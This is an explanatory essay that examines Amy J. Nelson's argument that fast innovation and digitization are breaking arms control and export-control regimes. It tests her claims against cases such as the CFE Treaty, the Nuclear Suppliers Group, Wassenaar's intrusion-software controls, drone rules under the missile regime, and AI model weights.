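# Amy J. Nelson's argument that emerging technologies erode arms control

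## What does Nelson argue, and what kind of arms control does she mean?

Arms control is the system of agreements, organizations and procedures through which states limit certain weapons. Much of it dates from the Cold War and deals with large physical objects such as missiles, tanks and centrifuges. Amy J. Nelson, an American political scientist, argues that the system is breaking down because weapons technology now changes faster than the rules. A design file can cross a border by email, and no inspector can count it. In *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control* (2022), she writes that governments built the system for threats that could be "seen and counted". In her view, it has fallen behind because innovation has sped up, weapons designs have become digital, and both changes help weapons technology spread. She also blames violations and withdrawals, which had already weakened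 the treaties. Her argument about technology rests on an older one about why negotiators came to rely so heavily on counting.

Nelson studied decision-making before she worked on arms control. She ran brain-imaging experiments on human choice at New York University in 2003 and 2004, according to a curriculum vitae posted by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. She was an intern with the American arms control delegation in Vienna in 2011 and received her doctorate from Berkeley in 2013. Until 2015 she worked on contract as a policy analyst in the State Department office that regulates American arms exports. She later held research posts at the National Defense University (2018 to 2021) and Brookings (from 2021). She now directs the Future Security Scenarios Lab at New America, another Washington think tank.

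Nelson developed the argument over thirteen years. Her dissertation, *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (2013), dealt with treaty negotiations. In January 2018 she gave a lecture in Italy, *The Impact of Emerging Technologies on Arms Control Regimes*, and that April she published a working paper, *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management*. A 2019 draft became "Innovation acceleration, digitization, and the crisis of nonproliferation systems", which the Forum on the Arms Trade lists as a March 2022 article in *The Nonproliferation Review*. Her essay on "breaking" arms control appeared a month later in *Lawfare*, an online publication on law and national security. In January 2025 the *Journal of Strategic Studies* published *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, on new military technologies and strategic stability (when rivals have little reason to strike first or to race for more weapons). Stanford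 University Press published her book, *The Arms Control Paradox*, in September 2026.

### Treaties and control lists

Nelson uses "arms control" to cover both treaties in which rivals cap their own weapons and check each other's compliance, and export control regimes, in which supplier states agree on what they will not freely sell to others. Specialists often classify export controls as nonproliferation, but Nelson has used the broad sense from the start. Her dissertation counts the regulation of arms transfers as one means of arms control, alongside limits on weapons, test bans, prohibitions of dangerous military activities, and transparency measures. She uses "regime" to mean the whole set of treaties, export rules, bodies and norms that together restrain one kind of weapon.

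The Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty shows how the treaty kind works. Sixteen members of NATO and six of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed it in Paris on November 19, 1990. Its purpose was to make a surprise attack with conventional forces impossible anywhere between the Atlantic and the Urals. It gave each alliance the same ceilings in five categories of equipment, and it required each to keep part of its ground equipment in storage:

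| Equipment | Ceiling for each alliance | Minimum in storage | Maximum in active units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 3,500 | 16,500 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 30,000 | 2,700 | 27,300 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 3,000 | 17,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | none | 6,800 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | none | 2,000 |

No single country could hold more than about a third of the equipment that the treaty allowed. Each state declared how many tanks it had and where it kept them, and reported changes. Other parties then sent inspectors to the declared sites to compare the vehicles in the yard with the figures on paper. This is verification: the inspections, data exchanges and monitoring by which parties check that the others keep an agreement. A cartoon in the 2018 lecture reduces the treaty to two lines, with one negotiator proposing ceilings and the other asking where the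 tanks are. (On the slide Nelson dates the treaty to 1989, which is when the talks opened.)

Even tanks and soldiers are hard to count if a government will not cooperate. The Mutual and Balanced Force Reduction talks opened in 1973 and ended in 1989 without an agreement. NATO and the Warsaw Pact never agreed on how many troops the Pact had. Negotiators then finished the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in less than two years, after the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections and deeper cuts on his own side. Nelson credits the treaty's durability more to the flow of information than to its limits on weapons, and in 2013 she called it arguably the most durable multilateral conventional arms treaty in history. That description was generous even in 2013, because Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2007. Russia formally withdrew in 2023.

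An export control regime has no ceilings and no inspectors. Its members agree on a control list of goods, software and technical data, and each member then writes the list into its own law, so that a company wanting to export a listed item must apply for a license, which the government may refuse. Membership is voluntary and the commitments are not legally binding. Nelson names four such regimes in the lecture:

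- The Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, such as radar, sensors and lasers.
- The Nuclear Suppliers Group (1974) covers materials and equipment that could help a country build a nuclear bomb, and grew out of the alarm over India's first nuclear test.
- The Australia Group (1985) covers chemicals, biological agents and equipment that could serve chemical or biological weapons.
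- The Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) covers missiles, drones and the parts and know-how for building them.

Treaties and control lists can fail separately. A treaty weakens when its parties can't count what they have limited, while a control list weakens when it omits a dangerous item or when the item never passes through customs or a similar checkpoint. Nelson can treat them as one system because both depend on someone identifying a particular thing and knowing where it is. But evidence that one is failing is not necessarily evidence about the other, and most of her technological examples concern lists.

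### Why negotiators count

The 2018 working paper offers a psychological explanation for the habit of counting, and it starts from a distinction in decision theory. Under risk, a decision-maker does not know what will happen but does know the probability of each outcome. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are missing too. The difference matters because the standard rule for rational choice needs them. If an action leads to outcomes worth u₁, u₂, … uₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its expected value is

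p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

and the decision-maker picks the action with the highest total. Take away the p's and there is nothing to add up.

Nelson uses a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg to illustrate how people react when they don't know the probabilities. An urn holds 100 balls, red and black, in an unknown mix. In the usual version, a second urn holds exactly 50 of each. Most people choose the second urn when offered a prize for drawing red, and most of them choose it again when the prize is for drawing black. The first choice would make sense if fewer than half the balls in the first urn were red, and the second if fewer than half were black, but both can't be true. So people are avoiding the unknown odds themselves rather than acting on a private estimate of them. If they can't avoid unknown odds, they put off the decision, and if they can't put it off, they fall back on rules of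 thumb, or heuristics.

In Nelson's account, arms negotiators face the mystery urn because they can't be very confident in their intelligence agencies' estimates of what a rival has and what it intends. The other side's data may be false. Events outside the talks may wreck a deal, as when the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan kept the United States from ratifying the second strategic arms limitation treaty, SALT II. Leaders and technology also change. In 2018, Nelson treated technology as one of many sources of uncertainty, but by her 2022 essay it was central to her argument.

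Nelson proposes three "security-specific heuristics," shortcuts that negotiators use to picture a future war. She doesn't claim that delegations reproduce the biases psychologists find in individuals.

Worst-case thinking means planning around the most devastating outcome. Nelson's example is President Dwight Eisenhower, who warned in the 1950s that atomic war would destroy civilization and, she writes, came to favor cutting the American arsenal unilaterally. This is a poor example because the American nuclear stockpile grew roughly twentyfold during his presidency, and a unilateral cut is not a negotiated ceiling. The dissertation offers a better example, the 1986 Reykjavik summit, where fear of nuclear doomsday helped push Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev toward abolishing whole classes of weapons.

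Limited-theater thinking means imagining a war fought with one kind of weapon or in one place. Reykjavik is again the example: the two leaders negotiated over missiles as though no other weapons would be used, and they didn't count British and French intermediate-range weapons. Nelson acknowledges that politics may have played a part in the omission. The evidence in her own dissertation suggests that it played a large part. She reports there that Gorbachev had offered to set those weapons aside in letters to Reagan in January and September 1986, which looks more like bargaining than a mental shortcut because he made the concession in writing months ahead.

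Low-dimension thinking means replacing a complicated comparison with a simple one. Nelson draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who observed that it is very hard to estimate what weapons would do in a war but easy to find out how many each side owns. Governments therefore fixate on the number and on which side is behind.

A case Nelson mentions only briefly shows the trouble with the number. In the early 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how many Soviet SS-20 missiles equaled one American Pershing, and the talks stalled. The SS-20 carried three warheads and had a range of about 5,000 kilometers. The Pershing II carried one warhead and had a range of about 1,800 kilometers, but it was far more accurate. Suppose each side has 100 missiles. They are equal in missiles, but the Soviet Union leads 300 to 100 in warheads. The United States has the advantage in what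 each could do to the other superpower, since a Pershing II in West Germany could hit Soviet territory within minutes and an SS-20 in Europe could not reach Washington. Each measure is correct, but none settles parity, because parity depends on which danger a government cares about most. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated both missiles, so the two sides no longer had to agree on how many of one equaled the other.

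That outcome fits the last step in Nelson's explanation, in which each shortcut turns an open-ended danger into a specific loss that negotiators treat as a risk to reduce. They cap existing weapons or abolish a whole category, and they rely on verification to make cheating less likely. They also keep the agreement narrow and short, on the legal scholar Richard Bilder's reasoning that a smaller commitment exposes a state to smaller losses. Nelson agrees that states do this but thinks they should not. She argues that such goals give negotiators something definite to agree on, but that the agreements do not last because they make no allowance for unforeseen changes. She proposes "uncertainty management" instead, meaning arms control that stays useful as capabilities, intentions and technology change.

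Verification falls on both sides of this divide because it lowers the risk of cheating and also supplies information that helps a government adapt. Nelson acknowledges the overlap in her dissertation but leaves it unresolved, and the working paper lists verification in both columns. She therefore objects to numerical limits that come with little else, not to inspection.

Much of this was not new. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin had argued in 1961 that arms control should make war less likely, and less destructive if it came, and that smaller arsenals would not necessarily do either. In a new edition in 1985, they complained that negotiators since the first SALT agreement had concentrated on numerical limits for all kinds of weapons. The model they preferred was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defenses against missiles. A country with good defenses might be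 tempted to strike first because it could withstand the weakened retaliation, so limiting defenses removed a reason to start a war. Nelson restates their criticism in terms of uncertainty, but she differs from them on one point, which she does not discuss. Schelling and Halperin wanted negotiators to ban specific destabilizing systems instead of counting everything, while Nelson lists the elimination of whole categories of weapons alongside numerical ceilings as a risk-reducing habit. Her 2025 article is closer to their position, because it favors arms control aimed at the qualities of weapons over their quantities.

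### The negotiation dataset

To test these ideas, Nelson built a dataset of arms control talks between 1945 and 2010. In the lecture, she says it covers 42 negotiations and 43 resulting agreements, but the dissertation's data chapter lists 43 negotiations (21 bilateral and 22 multilateral), of which 35 produced an agreement and eight failed. The United States took part in every negotiation. Nelson left out talks driven mainly by humanitarian groups, such as those on landmines and cluster munitions, and talks among more than 55 states, which her coding software could not handle. Students did the coding, and she notes that ideally a second round would have checked their consistency. The dataset includes Wassenaar and the missile regime but not the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the Australia Group.

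Her main positive finding is that states were less likely to withdraw from agreements that scored above 3 on her scale of 0 to 7. Each agreement could earn one point for breadth and one for each of six features such as verification, data exchange and review conferences. The sample is small, though, and 24 of the 35 agreements were still in force when she wrote, so most of the withdrawals that could have tested the pattern had yet to happen. Since then, both the United States and Russia have left the Open Skies Treaty, whose purpose was transparency.

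The other half of her claim, that ceilings make agreement easier to reach, had weaker support. Eight of 11 talks on limiting nuclear weapons succeeded, compared with 16 of 20 for all talks with a nuclear component. In the dissertation, Nelson concedes that it "would be an overstatement to say the data support that claim." She repeats the claim in the working paper five years later, writing that risk reduction helps negotiators reach agreements, but not necessarily durable ones. She gives a bracketed note, "My unpublished data," in place of a citation.

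## How do new technologies get past existing controls?

Nelson argues that faster innovation and digitization help weapons technology spread and leave states and armed groups with military potential that nobody has counted. In *Innovation Acceleration, Digitization, and the Arms Control Imperative* (2019), Nelson warns that these pressures are converging to create "unmanageable conditions".

### Speed, files and hidden potential

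In her account, two things drive the speed-up. Governments want new weapons and pay for them, which she calls technology pull. Private companies also invent things for civilian customers that turn out to have military uses, which she calls technology push. In *Innovation and Its Discontents*, Nelson (2020) describes a race that reinforces itself. An army that buys a commercial product gains an advantage, but rivals can soon buy, copy or steal it, so the army has to buy again. Each round shortens the time between the completion of an invention and its export, legal or illegal. Officials need that time to work out what an invention could do and whether to control it. A month after her lecture, CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, similarly predicted that advances will spread quickly and governments will struggle to contain them because commercial firms drive much of the progress.

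The second link is digitization. Engineers now keep the drawings for existing weapons as files, the weapons themselves run on software, and some newer technologies, such as malware, have no physical form. Export controls suit weapons technology that spreads outward from a few advanced centers of production, because a handful of supplier states can agree on a list and watch what leaves. But a file can reach a buyer on another continent as easily as one next door, and because the original stays where it was, nobody notices anything missing.

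Nelson uses the term "diffusion" for the spread of weapons technology despite controls. "Latency" is the military potential of technology an actor already holds, which the actor could develop later. For example, a country might legally import metal printers for its aircraft industry and learn five years later to print missile parts with them. The import would have broken no rule, and an inspector counting missiles in the meantime would have found none.

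3D printing, Nelson's favorite example, fits the last two links in her argument better than the first. Inventors patented the first 3D printers in the 1980s, and in 2015 Nelson called the technology "deceptively old". It spread later because the early patents expired, the machines improved and prices fell. Regulators had some thirty years to prepare, so they can't have failed because the technology was invented too quickly.

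### Lags, gaps and attachments

In her 2022 essay, Nelson describes two ways new technologies get past a control regime. A lag occurs when a technology belongs on a control list but members haven't added it yet. Her example is certain 3D printers. A gap occurs when a technology falls outside what existing agreements cover. Her example is malware, which regulators have struggled even to define. Members can close a lag by updating the list, while a gap may require a new agreement. She adds that even where controls are effective, someone can send the controlled technology abroad as an email attachment, a problem neither remedy solves.

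Export controls have partly caught up with 3D printers. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen (2026), in *Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment*, a study for the United Nations disarmament research institute, report that the Wassenaar list now covers certain high-end printers, the lasers inside them and some metal powders. The Missile Technology Control Regime's list still does not mention 3D printing, although its wording on "specially designed" production equipment can cover a printer. Cheaper printers remain uncontrolled because they fall below technical thresholds that members set partly to spare civilian industry, so updating the lists faster would not cover them.

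Both regimes also have catch-all clauses, which let a government block the export of an unlisted item. Under Wassenaar, for instance, a member can act if the item could help produce weapons of mass destruction, or military equipment in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. In principle, these clauses narrow many of the lags and gaps that worry Nelson, but an official has to know or suspect what the buyer intends. That is hard to tell from an export form, because the form for a printer that makes dental implants looks the same whoever orders it.

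Wassenaar's controls already cover "technical data", such as blueprints and build files, and "technical assistance", such as training, so emailing a controlled design abroad needs a license just as shipping the part does. The problem with email attachments is enforcing that requirement. But governments interpret the rules differently, and Grand-Clément and Reinertsen note that companies can't always tell how the rules apply to files on a cloud server.

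### Following one design file

Printing a weapon part begins with a computer-aided design (CAD) file, a three-dimensional drawing of the object. Software then cuts the drawing into thin layers and writes instructions for the printer, which builds the part layer by layer. Someone usually has to clean, heat or machine the result before it works. Export controls apply at several points in this process, but the authorities can see only one of them clearly.

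| Step | Control that can apply | What the authorities can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Someone designs the part | If the part is on a list, the file counts as controlled technical data, but export law does not stop anyone drawing it at home | Very little |
| The file goes abroad by email, upload or shared server | The sender needs an export license | Nothing at customs; an audit, a tip or a forensic search may reveal the transfer later |
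| A machine prints the part | Exporters need licenses for listed printers, lasers and powders, but not for ordinary desktop printers | Orders and shipments of the listed goods |
| Someone finishes and tests the part | Training and advice can count as controlled technical assistance | Some contracts and visits, but rarely advice given online |

The Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol, is an example of the second step. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas nonprofit, posted its printing files online. The State Department office where Nelson worked until 2015 ordered the group to take them down. Officials argued that posting the files amounted to exporting technical data for an item on the United States Munitions List, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, according to Nelson's *The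 Truth About 3-D Printing and Nuclear Proliferation* (2015).

As the State Department read the law, existing rules already covered the pistol's files, so the pistol did not exploit a lag or a gap. The government enforced those rules, but it could act only after copies had spread. Defense Distributed sued on free-speech and other grounds, and the government settled in 2018. Control over such files passed to the Commerce Department in May 2021, after an appeals court lifted an order that had blocked the move. Under the Federal Register notice *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021), anyone posting a file needs a license first if software can turn it, with little or no further work, into instructions for making a gun or its frame or receiver. This is an exception to the general American rule that export controls do not cover published material. *The Commerce Department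 Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation*, from the gun-control group Everytown, calls the exception inadequate. The regulation covers files that are "ready for insertion" into a machine, so its reach depends largely on how broadly officials read those words.

The controls do seem to have changed how Defense Distributed publishes its files. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Krause records that the group has distributed its files again since 2020, but now screens visitors and excludes people outside the United States. It also excludes people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms license, because the state made it a crime in 2018 to send them such files. The court upheld the dismissal of the group's challenge to that law, holding that the Constitution's protection of speech does not extend to purely functional code with no expressive use,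 and that the group had not given enough facts to show that its own code was different. Defense Distributed has since asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. Governments cannot put the same pressure on the people who saved the files in 2013 as on a publisher with a known address.

In 2015, Nelson asked what would stop someone from posting the design of a rotor for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge online. Her answer, in effect, was nothing. But she was replying to a warning by the political scientists Matthew Kroenig and Tristan Volpe, which the Carnegie Endowment (2015) republished, that countries might print "the pieces of the nuclear jigsaw" before anyone noticed, and she thought the alarm premature. Anyone with the design would still need special steel, which the Nuclear Suppliers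 Group already controlled, including in powder form. The printed part would also need expert finishing, and engineers were still working out how to do it. Her 2022 essay omits these qualifications and lists centrifuge components beside handguns and grenades as things that people can print from shared files.

### What has 3D printing actually produced?

The evidence since then supports the more cautious view Nelson took in 2015. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen find that armed forces and their suppliers mainly print parts, such as brackets, fuel nozzles and tank connectors. Most printed missile hardware also consists of components, though the American company Raytheon is often cited for printing 80 percent of a guided missile. Quality varies between machines and batches, which makes parts hard to certify, and printing is too slow for mass production. Drones are an exception, since manufacturers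 can print whole airframes and even complete aircraft. Ukraine has printed drone parts and bomb casings during the war.

Armed groups and criminals have gained more from printing simple weapons. In Myanmar, 3D printing has become a "key enabler" for insurgents making small arms and munitions, according to United Nations research that Grand-Clément and Reinertsen cite. The insurgents also print some drone parts. Elsewhere, people have used printed guns in crimes and terrorist attacks, although these guns still tend to be less durable than factory-made ones. Nelson was right when she wrote in 2015 that the immediate danger lay in conventional weapons.

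The evidence on nuclear weapons counts against Nelson's argument. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* accepts her point that digitization makes diffusion harder to control, but treats diffusion as only the first of four stages. A recipient must also put the technology to use and fit it into an existing program, and other states may then act to contain the result. Montgomery's main case is A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who stole centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco. The plans were incomplete, contained errors and did not explain the designers' choices. By one estimate, Pakistan took six years to finish a working design, against an average of two for countries that developed simpler machines themselves. Pakistan eventually got its centrifuges, so the missing know-how only delayed it. Montgomery also finds no evidence that 3D printing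 has raised the risk of weapons of mass destruction spreading, but relies on a 2017 study for this.

### Four technologies that resist counting

In her 2018 slides, Nelson applies the argument to cyber threats, additive manufacturing (3D printing), synthetic biology, and a group of AI, robotics and autonomous systems. Her reasons differ more across these technologies than the shared label "emerging technology" suggests.

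For cyber threats, Nelson says that verification and attribution (establishing who carried out an attack) are "impossible". Counting cyberweapons also makes little sense, because anyone can copy a program for free and hide it on an ordinary computer. The Arms Control Association's *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (2020) reports the same worry, that cyber operations and AI are harder to quantify and monitor than the weapons in earlier agreements. Nelson adds that governments do not agree on what a cyberweapon is. A tool that a company uses to test its own network may also let an intruder break into it, a problem that complicated Wassenaar's attempt to control intrusion software.

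Nelson uses two diplomatic efforts to show the difficulty. In 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed an International Code of Conduct for Information Security at the United Nations. They submitted a revised version in 2015, but the UN never adopted it. Besides attribution and the missing definition, Nelson lists as obstacles disputes over how international law applies, differences over privacy, and changing technology. The United States and China reached a narrower understanding in September 2015. They agreed not to steal companies' secrets for commercial gain and to cooperate with each other's requests for information about attacks. Nelson wondered whether this understanding could serve as a model for an American agreement with Russia.

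That understanding is hard to reconcile with her claim that attribution is impossible. A year earlier, American prosecutors had indicted five Chinese military officers by name for hacking into American companies, and the charges were part of the pressure that led to the deal. Governments can attribute attacks, though the process can be slow and the findings disputed. The understanding also worked without anyone counting tools, because it restricted a kind of behavior rather than the tools themselves. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

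The main difficulty Nelson sees with additive manufacturing is that nobody can trace a digital transfer. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen add that it could make weapons harder to count. The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms asks governments to report the complete weapons they import, export or buy from their own industry. Few report the domestic purchases, so if countries printed weapons at home instead of importing them, some would no longer appear in the register.

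Nelson's boldest claim is about synthetic biology, and it has the least support. In a slide, Nelson describes the gene-editing method CRISPR as cheap, available through legitimate markets, and able to help someone create lethal viruses with "relative ease and speed". Nelson also places CRISPR outside the scope of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons. That is true of the laboratory tool but misleading, because the treaty does cover weapons made with it. The treaty bans biological agents that have no peaceful justification "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies to edited viruses as well as natural ones. The treaty's lack of inspectors would have been a stronger argument, since without them nobody can routinely check whether a laboratory with ordinary equipment is doing permitted work.

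Nelson's argument about AI, robotics and autonomy rests more on diffusion than on verification. The technology spreads rapidly because it is digital, dual-use, often open-source and grew out of commercial advances. Much about its military use was also unknown. The slide mentions the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, and says that fear of stifling innovation and the complexity of the subject hold such efforts back. Her 2020 report argues that governments can't feasibly limit the spread of technologies if they can't tell which ones will serve military purposes. It also notes that the United States had no way of measuring its own progress in putting AI on the battlefield, which would make a negotiated ceiling hard to define.

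The same report describes a technology transfer that happened through a corporate takeover, without any shipment or email. The Chinese company Midea acquired sensitive robotics technology when it took over the German robot maker Kuka. Germany tightened its rules on foreign investment only afterward.

Diffusion has since gone further than the term "open-source" on Nelson's slide implied. A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run and adapt the model. Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek have put the weights of large language models online for anyone to download, and OpenAI did so in August 2025. In 2024, Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, described a tool for military intelligence work that they had built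 on Meta's Llama model. Meta's license prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to take the model back.

American policy has moved away from controlling weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted weights that developers had published. According to NIPP, an American defense think tank, the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, two days before it was due to take effect, and said it would have stifled innovation. After the repeal, export controls were tighter on the files for a plastic pistol than on the published weights of a large AI model.

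NIPP argues that AI does not suit limits based on counting because countries compete over the inputs, including computing power, chip factories, skilled people and energy. Some of those inputs are physical, however, and customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips even though they can't stop a download. Nelson's 2020 report calls semiconductors a vital enabling technology for AI and notes that Congress had already singled them out for stricter export controls.

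## Why has updating the rules not kept pace, and what does Nelson propose?

Nelson proposes updating control lists to fix lags, which she calls "control-list modernization", and adding agreements or bodies to fill gaps, which she calls "regime augmentation". In her 2018 lecture, she argues that updates often succeed in response to a crisis, but that the process is otherwise cumbersome and seldom works. Her three main cases concern nuclear suppliers, hacking software and drones. All three involved delays, but the speed of invention was not the main cause of any of them.

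### The nuclear list: Iraq or Iran?

India's 1974 nuclear test relied on Canadian and American technology. After the test, several countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 they published a "trigger list" of items made specifically for nuclear use. Exporting these items would require safeguards, meaning inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The list left out dual-use goods until 1992, although Nelson writes in her 2022 essay that the suppliers created the group to control dual-use technology.

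She also gives two explanations for the 1992 change: the crisis over Iraq's weapons program in her slides, and Iran's use of unregulated technology in her essay. The group's own history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the United States of America* (2012), supports the Iraq explanation. Iraq had bought dual-use goods outside the guidelines and used them to build items on the trigger list, and this discovery gave "major impetus" to the new controls. The history's account of their origin does not mention Iran.

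Iraq explains why the suppliers acted when they did, but not why they took so long. Using British archives, Stewart (2025) shows in *Finally a functional regime* that suppliers had already raised the problem of dual-use goods, then called "grey areas," at their meetings between 1975 and 1977. By 1976, Britain knew that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, electrical devices with many industrial uses. Some high-frequency models can drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The group stopped meeting in 1977, so British officials asked manufacturers and other governments one by one to block sales. Some countries agreed, but the resulting controls were slow and uneven.

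Politics kept the group from meeting. France refused to make nuclear exports conditional on inspections of all the buyer's nuclear facilities, and worried that developing countries would see further meetings as suppliers uniting against them. The Carter administration cared most about reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel, and pursued it in a separate international study.

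The suppliers met again in The Hague in March 1991, and by then France was ready to accept full inspections. A working group then needed only four meetings over nine months to draw up the dual-use controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *1992 Public statement Warsaw* (1992) announced a list of some 65 items and said that "a significant gap" had closed. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group, later rejected the idea that Iraq had suddenly revealed the dual-use problem, but he credited the Gulf War with winning support for a quick agreement. Nelson is therefore right about the crisis, but it overcame a political deadlock over technology that officials had understood for about fifteen years.

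### Hacking tools and the people who fix them

The Wassenaar Arrangement's attempt to control hacking tools is better evidence for the obstacles Nelson lists: fear of stifling innovation, objections from industry, and the difficulty of foreseeing a rule's indirect effects. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, activists and researchers found governments in Libya and Bahrain using European surveillance products. In December 2013, Wassenaar's members expanded their dual-use list to include tools connected with "intrusion software" and systems for monitoring internet traffic on large networks.

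They defined intrusion software as software that is specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that also extracts or changes data or makes the device follow outside instructions. They controlled the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, but not the software itself. One such system is the console from which a police force runs spyware on a suspect's phone. They also controlled the technology for developing intrusion software, including technical know-how.

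The control on know-how alarmed security researchers. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser often writes a short program that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real, and sends the program to the browser's maker with an explanation. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, so the researcher might need an export license to report the flaw to a maker abroad.

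In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to put the controls into American law. Companies objected that it would stop them from sharing information about attacks and hamper "bug bounty" programs, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Google warned that it might need thousands of licenses. Nelson blames overly broad language about "cybersecurity items", but that phrase came from the American proposal, not from Wassenaar's list. The European Union had already adopted the Wassenaar entries with much less protest.

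The department withdrew its proposal, and in 2016 the United States asked the other members to change the list itself. The members could not agree that year. In December 2017 they exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who had started Microsoft's bug bounty program, helped the American delegation negotiate the change. Nelson's slides, from a month after the change, still describe the discussions as ongoing. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

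Industry's objections delayed the controls, but they also exposed a mistake in the first text. Members had agreed on that text fairly quickly and then spent four years correcting it, so a faster process would not necessarily have produced working controls sooner.

### Drones and a list that caught too much

The Missile Technology Control Regime's original 1987 list already covered drones, though Nelson dates the effort to add them to 1992. The list placed any drone able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers in the same top category as a large ballistic missile, and members agreed to a "strong presumption" against exporting anything in that category. The regime at first dealt with missiles for nuclear weapons, and in the early 1990s members extended it to the delivery of chemical and biological weapons.

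By the 2010s, critics in the United States thought the list covered too much. The American Reaper drone takes off from a runway, carries out surveillance or strikes, and returns to base, but its range and payload put it in the top category. Meanwhile, China, which does not belong to the regime, was selling armed drones to countries such as Iraq and Saudi Arabia.

In October 2016 the United States and some 40 other countries tried augmentation by issuing a joint declaration on the export and use of armed drones. They affirmed that international law applies to such drones and that exporters should consider a buyer's record and be open about sales. The declaration was not binding and created no list or organization. China, Israel and Turkey, all major makers of armed drones, did not join.

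The United States then proposed easing the regime's treatment of slower drones, but the members did not reach consensus. In July 2020 the first Trump administration made the change alone, treating large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometers per hour as if they belonged in the less restricted category. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review exports of advanced drones much as it reviews exports of crewed aircraft. Nelson had already listed American "erosion" among the missile regime's problems in 2018. Her general account concerns dangerous technologies that are missing from lists, whereas these drones were listed and a leading member decided that the restriction was too burdensome.

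### One veto, many lists

Regimes do make routine updates without a crisis. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and ceramic composites that year. They also dropped certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. Nelson's phrase "low success rate" describes contested additions more fairly than it describes these routine updates.

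Adding contested items to the Wassenaar control list has become harder since 2022. Wassenaar works by consensus, and Russia is one of its 42 members. Since invading Ukraine, Russia has used its veto to block changes to the list, according to *EU updates dual-use control list*, an analysis by the international law firm Hogan Lovells. The pandemic had already disrupted the regime's work, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) records that members held no plenary between 2019 and late 2022. Nelson's 2018 slides do not name the consensus rule as an obstacle, although her 2019 draft mentions "political setbacks".

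Like-minded governments have responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Finland and Sweden introduced national lists. In September 2024 the United States imposed controls on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment and some metal 3D printers, and waived the license requirement for exports to countries with equivalent rules. A year later the European Commission updated the EU's list to include items that EU members supported but the regimes could not agree on unanimously (University of Liège, 2025). Agence Europe's *EU updates its list of dual-use items subject to export controls* (2025) names quantum technologies, semiconductors and advanced computing among the additions.

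SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* notes that Wassenaar members had already proposed and discussed the items that states later adopted separately. This weakens Nelson's claim that technologies emerge too quickly for working groups to keep up, because the experts had identified what they wanted to control and one government stopped them from adding it. Separate national lists get around the veto, but Hogan Lovells warns that they can differ in wording, legal form and coverage. They also do not bind Wassenaar members that choose not to copy them.

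The Trump administration withdrew another national measure, the January 2025 rule on AI model weights, citing the danger of stifling innovation. In 2018, Nelson had named that danger as one of the obstacles.

### From four steps to threat-based controls

Nelson's 2018 lecture ends with four recommendations:

- Modernize the existing regimes. Members should update lists faster, make their working groups more transparent, and coordinate better with one another and with industry. Nelson calls this a "partial, near-term solution".
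- Assess the threat. Governments should map which technologies are coming, when they will be ready, how people could use them and who is likely to want them.
- Look for trends across technologies. Officials should consider effects on the battlefield and on regulation first, then diffusion, then convergence (one technology making another more powerful), and finally effects on alliances.
- Pursue alternatives to arms control. Examples include agreements to destroy outdated weapons before they reach the black market, work with industry on detection and countermeasures, and closer cooperation with allies.

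By 2022 Nelson had largely dropped the alternatives and was focusing on repairing the regimes. She still wanted faster updates, and now called for "prominent and continuous" participation by industry. The hacking-tools case supports involving industry, since outside expertise helped correct the text. But companies have a commercial interest in weaker controls, and her slides list industry's "vested interest" as a barrier to controlling cyber threats.

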